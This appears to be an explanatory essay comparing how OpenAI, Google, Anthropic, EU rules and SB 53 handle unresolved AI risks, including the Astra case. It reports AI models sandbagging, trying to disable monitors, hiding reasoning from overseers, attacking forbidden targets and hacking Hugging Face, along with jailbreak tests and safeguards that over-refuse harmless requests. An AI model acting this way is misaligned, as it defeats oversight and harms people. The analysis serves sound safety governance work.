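OpenAI based the criteria partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, had nearly the same list. It had no separate criterion for measurability, but it did ask for scenarios that testers could simulate. Meta planned to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario if the company couldn't reduce the risk. It would not release a model that gave significant help toward such a scenario.

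Three capabilities meet all of OpenAI's criteria, and each has two thresholds:

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important vulnerabilities automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
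| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches a High threshold. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires them during development, and it must halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

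OpenAI's High thresholds trigger different requirements in each category. In biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In AI self-improvement, it requires only stronger security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the framework was published, objects that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

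OpenAI starts with automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and it fixes a warning score for each test in advance. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available tools. If the results are unclear, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial. In its separate governance framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Missing evidence then counts against the model, as it does under the US military's rules for software. OpenAI gives this as an example of its caution but doesn't promise to do it every time.

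### Dangers that fail one of the criteria

A capability that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm can become a *Research Category*. OpenAI lists five, each with a "potential response":

| Research Category | What the model can do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, require a report on safeguards against misalignment |
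| Sandbagging | Perform very differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a conservative upper bound |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive overseers, collude with monitors or sabotage controls | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, show that the safeguards withstand this |
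| Nuclear and radiological | Give meaningful help with a nuclear or radiological threat | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Of these responses, the one to sandbagging is the most useful when a question is unanswered. In an invented example, a model gets 45 percent on a virology test whose warning score is 60 percent. Testers find that it does up to 20 points better on similar questions when it has no reason to hide its ability. OpenAI could improve the test until the model does its best. If that fails, OpenAI could assume that the true score may be as high as 65 percent and apply the safeguards. Like the maxmin rule, this second option requires only a defensible worst case, but someone first has to notice that the model is sandbagging and estimate by how much.

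Two of the responses apply only to a model that is already High or Critical in a Tracked Category, so neither applies to a model that sabotages its monitor but falls below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI seems to reason that a tendency to evade safeguards matters only in a model that can do severe harm. That justifies limiting the responses this way only if the Tracked Categories cover every route to severe harm. OpenAI evidently thinks they may not, since it defines autonomous replication as a way to cause severe harm *without* using the tracked capabilities.

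### Google's levels and alert thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also has two tiers. A *Critical Capability Level* is the point at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A *Tracked Capability Level*, new in this version, marks a risk of harm that is significant but not severe. Google therefore uses "tracked" for its less serious dangers, while OpenAI uses it for its most serious ones. Google doesn't define severe or significant harm with numbers.

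The Critical levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and accelerating or fully automating AI research. There are Tracked levels for a lesser degree of weapons help and for "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to understand its circumstances and get around oversight.

Google assesses a new model before its first external release and reassesses later versions if they are substantially more capable. Because a model might pass a Critical level between assessments, Google also sets *alert thresholds* slightly below these levels. For example, suppose a Critical level corresponds to a score of 80, new versions gain five points a month, and three months pass between assessments. The alert threshold should be no higher than 65. If progress speeds up to eight points a month, Google should lower the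 threshold to 56 or test more often.

Reaching an alert threshold doesn't stop a deployment by itself. Google then studies how close the model is to the Critical level and prepares a response, which usually means applying safeguards. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, it may move the alert threshold instead. That is sensible when the test has become too easy for current models, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google moved the threshold for that reason or to avoid acting on a valid warning.

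Google deems a model that reaches none of its levels an acceptable risk for further development and deployment, on the grounds that such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question. This rule amounts to assuming that *r*, the chance of a catastrophe through some unlisted behavior, is too small to affect the decision. Google keeps looking for new areas of risk and has other safety practices outside the framework, but the rule gives no reason to hold a model back because of a danger that Google hasn't yet listed.

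If a model reaches a level, Google has to decide whether safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. At a Critical level, it also needs a safety case. For misuse, Google requires these safeguards only before external deployment. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires them before high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build security infrastructure. Google never requires them before further development, but OpenAI does at its Critical thresholds.

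Google also recommends a security level for the weights of models that reach a Critical level, but it can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing them exceed the risks. Because publication is irreversible, this judgment needs at least as much evidence as any other in the framework, but Google doesn't set a stricter standard for it.

### How Anthropic replaced fixed levels with arguments

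Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of required protections called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

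Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now describes what a developer should be able to show with a "strong argument":

| What AI systems can do | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
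| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause one |
| Commit serious sabotage, in settings where people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access | The systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields | Neither users, including state-backed ones, nor malicious insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

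These arguments are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals. For the less advanced weapons and for sabotage, it expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons, its plan is less demanding than its recommendation. It promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, but the recommendation would probably require security against much stronger attackers. Anthropic could therefore carry out its full plan and still be unable to make the argument it recommends for every developer.

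Anthropic attributes this gap to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. The company still promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve models that meet its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
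- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If some competitors are careless, or if nobody can tell whether they are, neither promise applies. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it says it would strongly consider this in other cases. But whether an unanswered question about a model is blocking may depend on what other companies are doing.

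Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is closer to decision theory than a threshold is, because it compares the danger with what people would lose without the model. The obvious weakness is that the company estimating the benefits also earns money from deployment. The reports don't accompany every release, but Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

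### When a rival has already released something similar

All three companies allow arguments based on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what other models already pose. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A second unprotected model might raise the chance only to 1.1 percent, because most of the people who would misuse it already have the first one. Its marginal risk is then 0.1 percentage points, even though it would have created a 1 percent chance if it had come out first.

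But every developer can make the same argument. If ten companies each added 0.1 points, the total risk would double, and each could correctly say it caused only a small part of the increase.

OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weak, since the other developer may have almost no safeguards.

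Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it relies on that small marginal risk while the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it must also explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Google treats the abilities and protections of other public models as one factor in deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable, but attaches no such conditions.

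### What European and Californian law adds

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories decide in advance what would make each risk acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks don't meet those criteria. They must also include a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests understated its abilities, or people get around the safeguards.

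When a developer uses a safety margin, the less accurate its tests are, the earlier it has to apply safeguards. If tests might understate a model's score by up to 15 points, a developer with a threshold of 80 should apply its safeguards from 65. A better test that is off by at most five points would let it wait until 75. The developer can choose between gathering better evidence and accepting safeguards that may be unnecessary.

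OpenAI's governance framework explains how the company complies with the Code and California's SB 53. It covers cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model's remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until further safeguards bring the risk down to that level. In the EU, OpenAI also has to reassess the risk if new capabilities, new uses or a serious incident significantly undermine its original justification. For its most capable models, it checks every six months whether its report needs an update.

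SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, and review both before deployment. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer can decide which unknowns are blocking. If the developer then doesn't follow its framework, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because precise commitments are easier to violate.

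### How much the wording leaves to judgment

None of the three company frameworks sets a numerical limit on the risk remaining after safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google's must bring it to an "acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends a "strong argument". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that, without a stated level of assurance, OpenAI's document "isn't much of a commitment".

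In the worked example, deploying the model was better than withholding it only if safeguards cut the risk at least sevenfold. One developer might accept a threefold cut while another required a hundredfold cut, and both could say they had followed the same text. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by setting a numerical limit.

In the companies' defense, nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is young. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and it would like outside bodies to judge.

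But a developer can be more precise without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI requires its staff to choose a measure for each safeguard and a score the safeguard must reach. Its suggested measures include how many resources expert testers need to get past a safeguard and how quickly the company fixes newly discovered weaknesses. If OpenAI published the required scores before testing a model, outsiders could check whether it kept to them.

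### Who makes the final decision

Because the wording is loose, a lot depends on who interprets it.

| Rules | Who decides | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The CEO or someone the CEO designates, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board, which can reverse it |
| Google | An "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name | Google doesn't specify this for individual models |
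| Anthropic | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must both approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| EU law | The company that provides the model | The European Commission |
| SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general, through the courts |

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make a decision without the group's participation, so the group can't block a release by disagreeing or delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports. In the EU, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees systemic risk.

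Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. An outside review is mandatory only when the report covers a model that meets the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they have no veto, and they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. At least 200 employees also see the complete report, which makes a serious gap harder to hide.

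No outsider can stop a deployment under any of the three company frameworks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

### One question under each set of rules

One of the gravest open questions is whether a model would resist oversight, and the frameworks treat it quite differently from one another. Suppose a new model tries to switch off its monitor in 2 of 1,000 test runs and fails both times. It scores below every threshold for biology, cyberattacks and AI research, but nobody knows whether it would make the same attempt in real use.

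OpenAI puts this behavior in its Research Category for undermining safeguards. Because the model isn't High in any Tracked Category, the listed response doesn't apply, and the question is a tolerated unknown. If the same model were High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would need safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. It could meet that requirement without establishing whether the model tends to resist, by arguing that the model can't carry out harmful tasks alone, that people and other AI systems would catch it in time, or that it has no access to the means of doing harm.

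Google would ask whether the model has reached its Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. This threshold is unusual because it depends partly on what Google doesn't know. If the model in the example also does badly on other stealth tests, it is below the level, and its risk counts as acceptable despite the two attempts. If it has reached the level, Google would have to show either that its safeguards are good enough or that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, which would be hard to show after the two attempts.

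Whether Anthropic treats an open question as blocking depends largely on how people use the model. A model that only answers customers' questions may not reach the threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. If a model helps to train its successor, has access to sensitive assets and is moderately capable of subterfuge, its developer should have a strong argument that it won't commit irreversible sabotage. Anthropic expects to have such an argument but doesn't guarantee that it will, and it commits to describing the evidence in its Risk Reports.

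The law requires developers to consider the question but doesn't settle it. Signatories of the EU Code must assess the risk of loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight, but it lets them set the threshold. OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control, ranging from deception in narrow, heavily prompted tests to stealth that monitoring can't reliably detect. It calls these tiers exploratory, apart from AI self-improvement.

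OpenAI and Google can both approve this model because they consider its abilities first. That is reasonable if the ability tests are reliable, since a model that can't evade a simple monitor is unlikely to evade a good one. But its successor may have the same tendency and much more skill. A developer that records the two attempts now will have a better idea of what to test in the next model.

### Does a threshold need something to measure?

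Critics of OpenAI's "measurable" criterion argue that it excludes the unknowns that matter most. The lack of a test doesn't make a danger smaller, and the behaviors people understand least will usually be the hardest to measure.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI made nuclear and radiological help a Research Category, though it doesn't doubt that a nuclear attack would be severe. It did so partly because outsiders can't fully study the subject without classified information, and partly because of physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Google includes nuclear threats in a Critical level, so it evidently thinks it can assess the danger well enough to set a threshold.

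Persuasion is the most disputed case. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework, where it became Critical when a model could "convince almost anyone to take action" on harmful beliefs. OpenAI dropped it from the second version (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that it was no longer even a Research Category.

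This example doesn't quite prove the critics' point. OpenAI said that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and that the risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm. It didn't say that persuasion was impossible to measure. Still, companies that do cover the danger have trouble measuring it. Google calls its Critical level for manipulation exploratory. Because of the law, OpenAI covers manipulation again in its governance framework, but it defines no tiers for the risk and prefers to rely on monitoring after release.

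Defenders of the criterion reply that a rule can't work unless some evidence could satisfy it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations. If a company had to rule out a danger for which it had no useful test, either it could never deploy anything or its managers would have to decide by instinct. A bad test isn't much better, since its result may be unable to change the decision, as in the worked example.

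Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to define a measurable threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that ruling out that its models had reached an earlier version was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it wanted. The current version applies if AI models could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if they seem to be doubling the pace of progress. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

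Anthropic clarified this definition in April and changed it again in July. Under the July version, the pace of progress has to rise in absolute terms for the threshold to apply. If AI tools made research twice as fast but other difficulties slowed it by half, the threshold wouldn't be met, even though progress would have been far slower without the tools. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The question is still worth asking because the company thinks fast automated research could very quickly bring on all the other dangers it lists.

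The defenders seem right that a developer needs a measurement to set a threshold, but it can take precautions without one. Measurability should affect how a company responds to a danger more than whether it responds. If nobody can measure a model's tendency to resist oversight, engineers can still use proxies such as its access to other systems. OpenAI's upper bound for sandbagging and Google's level for stealth already work this way, since under both, uncertainty itself leads to precautions. The drawback is that developers will sometimes restrict models that would have been harmless.

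OpenAI moved further in this direction in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had required a new form of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, adding about 20 percent to the computing needed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the process stops if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

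Under the 30-minute rule, an unanswered question is enough to stop the work, even if nobody has shown that the model has reached a capability threshold. The rule works only if the monitor raises an alert, so behavior that the monitor doesn't recognize would still go unchecked.

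## What happens when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out?

If tests can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, developers presume that the model has it and apply the matching safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on this basis in 2025, and in August 2026 the same presumption led OpenAI to slow its work on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 30-minute rule similarly stops a training run when staff can't explain an alert in time.

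### Who has to prove what

Under the presumption, a developer has to add safeguards unless it has evidence that the model *lacks* the dangerous capability. This leads to a different decision than waiting for evidence of danger whenever the evidence is unclear, which is common near a threshold. Suppose a model does well on written questions about growing viruses, but nobody has watched a novice use it in a laboratory. The presumption would require its developer to add safeguards, whereas a developer waiting for proof of danger would release the model as it is.

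Anthropic put the presumption in writing in version 2.2 of its scaling policy, from May 2025. To keep a model on the ordinary safeguards, staff had to do four things:

- map the likeliest and most serious threats, and argue that no threat they had left untested carried substantial risk;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that people with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful help from the model, even without its safety training;
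- forecast whether better techniques would raise its scores before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic couldn't make the case that a model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. The company expected that this uncertainty might last a long time, with no model demonstrably close to the threshold but no way to rule out the risk.

The demand for a complete map of threats is probably the hardest to meet, because the company must show that its own list has no serious gaps. It can't fill those gaps by presuming that a model has a dangerous capability, because it has no matching safeguards to apply unless somebody has named that capability.

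It makes sense to presume that a model has a named capability even when the probability is low. In the worked example, deploying without safeguards was the best choice only if the probability was below about 0.3 percent. A test that lowers the probability from 5 percent to 1 percent therefore doesn't rule out the capability well enough to change the decision. Developers should presume the capability more readily when safeguards lose less value, since the threshold falls to about 0.03 percent if the loss is 3 units instead of 30.

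The safeguards block some legitimate work and use extra computing power, and building them can delay a release. If Anthropic couldn't apply the required protections immediately, its policy was to use quicker measures that gave the same assurance or, if that wasn't possible, to replace the model with a weaker one.

### The first precautionary safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having decided whether the model needed them. Anthropic had not determined whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

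Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Its sessions with expert testers were also more worrying, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and didn't come near the threshold, so Anthropic didn't presume it had the capability.

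None of this showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic explained that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on. The company could release the model without an answer because it had started preparing the protections after Sonnet 3.7, before it knew any model would need them. *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that Anthropic might remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

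The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Vetted organizations could get exemptions for legitimate research. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, to slow down anyone trying to steal the model's weights.

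A developer that presumes a model has one level of capability must also consider the level above it. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 didn't need the stricter ASL-4 protections, and concluded that it didn't. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company had never publicly defined ASL-4, although it had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

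The objection is partly right. Anthropic had published the next weapons threshold, which concerned substantial help to state programs with expert teams, so it had something to test against. But it hadn't publicly worked out what protections a model above that threshold would need. This gap did no harm with Opus 4 because the model didn't reach the threshold. OpenAI's framework had a similar gap, and Astra did reach the relevant threshold.

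OpenAI had used the presumption twice before at its lower threshold, High. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company set out the safeguards it was preparing in biology in June 2025, as its models approached High in that area. The next month, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a computer for its user, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

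In February 2026, OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, though it lacked definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish. According to *GPT-5.4 System Card*, a news summary, OpenAI extended the new cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model in March.

### How OpenAI decided about GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model with Critical capability can attack well-defended systems in new ways without human guidance. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

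OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

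OpenAI also paused training for a different reason, after other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some training for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, said that the largest planned run was still on hold while smaller training runs and tests went ahead. The company moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

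The company restarted the largest run on August 28, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Because the hack and the doubts about Astra both contributed to the slowdown, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from the unanswered capability question.

In the meantime, OpenAI had gathered more evidence, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts asked Astra to break into widely used, well-defended software. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a web browser's protections. The experts then discovered that the browser version they had used lacked some of the usual defenses, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

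The benchmark results were harder to interpret. Astra got full marks on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it may have memorized some of them from its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

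Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This leaves some room for doubt about whether Astra is Critical, since one way to reach that threshold is to break into many hardened systems. OpenAI still designated Astra as Critical on September 1. If the designation was too high, the mistake made fairly little difference, because the company would have needed most of the same safeguards for a model it only suspected of being Critical.

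OpenAI did rule out the Critical level in biology for the same model. It used four tests that stand in for the design of dangerous organisms, such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein. Astra scored below the warning level on all four, including 0.528 against a level of 0.600 on one test and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. OpenAI chose the warning levels with advice from experts and describes its approach as preliminary. If it had set the first level at 0.500 instead of 0.600, Astra's result would have counted as a warning. Ruling out a capability this way therefore depends on the developer's choice of tests and warning levels as well as on the model's performance.

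OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after calling it Critical. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had recommended accepting the safeguards as sufficient, and the company's leaders agreed. The public got a version with strong restrictions on cybersecurity work, while a small group of testers got fuller access.

### What the safeguards caught and what they blocked

In the best-known result on Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test requests were *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusal training. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because other AI models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognize familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model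 it hadn't used to train Astra.

A failure rate of 8.5 percent would be far too high if refusals were the only safeguard. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten such prompts would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would have been more than 99 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is rarely enough for an attack. The test also left out the classifiers that check requests and answers and the staff who suspend suspicious accounts.

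Tests of the whole system gave better results. Four outside companies searched for jailbreaks that worked broadly without making the model much less capable, and found none. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI thinks any model of this type is likely to have some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

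The safeguards also have to stop Astra from attacking systems on its own initiative. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a forbidden target within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the target in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. In most products where Astra can use tools, a monitor watches its reasoning and actions. However, the monitor runs while Astra is acting, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. Astra is also better than its predecessor at hiding incriminating reasoning from the monitor.

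These protections block a lot of useful work. Security teams often write a small working attack to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently it needs fixing. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks by default and 92 percent with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, the company's program for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks that test an organization's defenses, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. Under the presumption, defenders therefore lose most of the model's value for this work until they get into the program. OpenAI also warned that the monitor might interrupt long tasks that had nothing to do with security.

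The biology safeguards show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that the safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. If one in every 1,000 biology requests were dangerous, safeguards with these error rates would refuse about 83 dangerous requests and 4,700 harmless ones out of every 100,000. That may well be justified to prevent a pandemic, but the people refused would mostly be students and scientists with ordinary questions.

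### Did OpenAI's rule work, or did it bend?

OpenAI's framework says that when a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

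There is a good case that the rule worked. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, more than three weeks before it was ready to say that Astra had the capability. It announced the suspicion within a day, stopped work that didn't meet the new controls and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. Axios said that the framework required the slowdown, and that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic had dropped a broader commitment to pause only six months earlier.

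Critics can reply that OpenAI never fully halted Astra's development. It continued training and testing that met the new controls throughout August, and it restarted the largest run four days before it called the model Critical. The company was also writing the requirements while they were holding up its most capable model. American nuclear regulators faced similar pressure when they had to settle safety questions about plants already under construction.

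Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on two details of the wording. The halt applies to a model that has *reached* Critical, and OpenAI didn't conclude until September 1 that its model had, though the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that the company expects to reach that level. The halt also lasts only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards. OpenAI listed stricter controls on August 7, so it could argue it had met this condition for any work that followed them. But it didn't present the list as the missing Critical standard, and on August 18 it was still promising to revise the framework. Forlini wrote at the time that it was hard to judge whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI hadn't yet published a full technical account of the hack.

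The rule seems to have made OpenAI slow down at about the right moment, but it set no standard for how good the safeguards had to be before work could resume, so the company decided that itself under commercial pressure. A stronger rule would require the developer to publish the safeguards for the next level before it starts training a model that might reach that level.

OpenAI moved partway in this direction with the safety documentation it proposed in September. But when it published the proposal, more than three weeks after Astra's release, it was still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

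### When presuming a capability settles the matter

Taken literally, the presumption is stricter than it looks. In the worked example, a sevenfold cut in risk was enough to justify deployment because the capability had only a 5 percent chance of being present. If the developer instead treats the capability as certainly present, the expected harm without safeguards is 10,000 units. Deployment with safeguards is worth 70 units before subtracting any harm, so the safeguards would have to cut the risk about 143-fold. The example's safeguards cut it a hundredfold, so they would be too weak if the capability were present, even though they are sufficient when its probability is 5 percent.

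A developer can mistakenly count the same doubt twice by adding safeguards because the capability may be present, then accepting weak ones because it may be absent. Acting on the 5 percent estimate is reasonable, but the developer shouldn't describe that as treating the capability as present. Once OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical, doubt about whether the capability was present could no longer justify any weakness in the safeguards.

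A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can presume the model has it. The developer can then release the model without learning whether it has the capability, if the safeguards would be strong enough for a model that did and tests can show that the model falls below the next capability threshold. Anthropic tried to meet both conditions with Opus 4. It had already paid outside researchers to attack its classifiers on an older model, and it tested Opus 4 against the next threshold.

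If nobody knows how strong the safeguards are, the presumption only replaces one open question with another that is hard to answer for the same reason. A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that the safeguard has no weaknesses, just as a model failing a test doesn't prove that it lacks a capability.

Presuming a catastrophic capability and adding safeguards is still often worthwhile for a hosted model, because the developer can keep repairing the safeguards after release. But in a note to its 2025 policy, Anthropic warned that if a developer published a model's weights, the safeguards might not be able to pass Anthropic's required tests, because users could probably remove the safeguards with further training. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights but presumes a catastrophic capability therefore has to keep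 them private until tests can rule the capability out.

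## How do developers judge the risk of misbehavior nobody has seen?

Assuming the worst and adding safeguards works less well for a propensity than for a capability. A developer that assumed a model was hostile would have to distrust everything it did, including code it wrote, experiments it ran and its reports on other models. Checking all of that closely enough to catch a skilled saboteur could take more effort than doing the work without the model.

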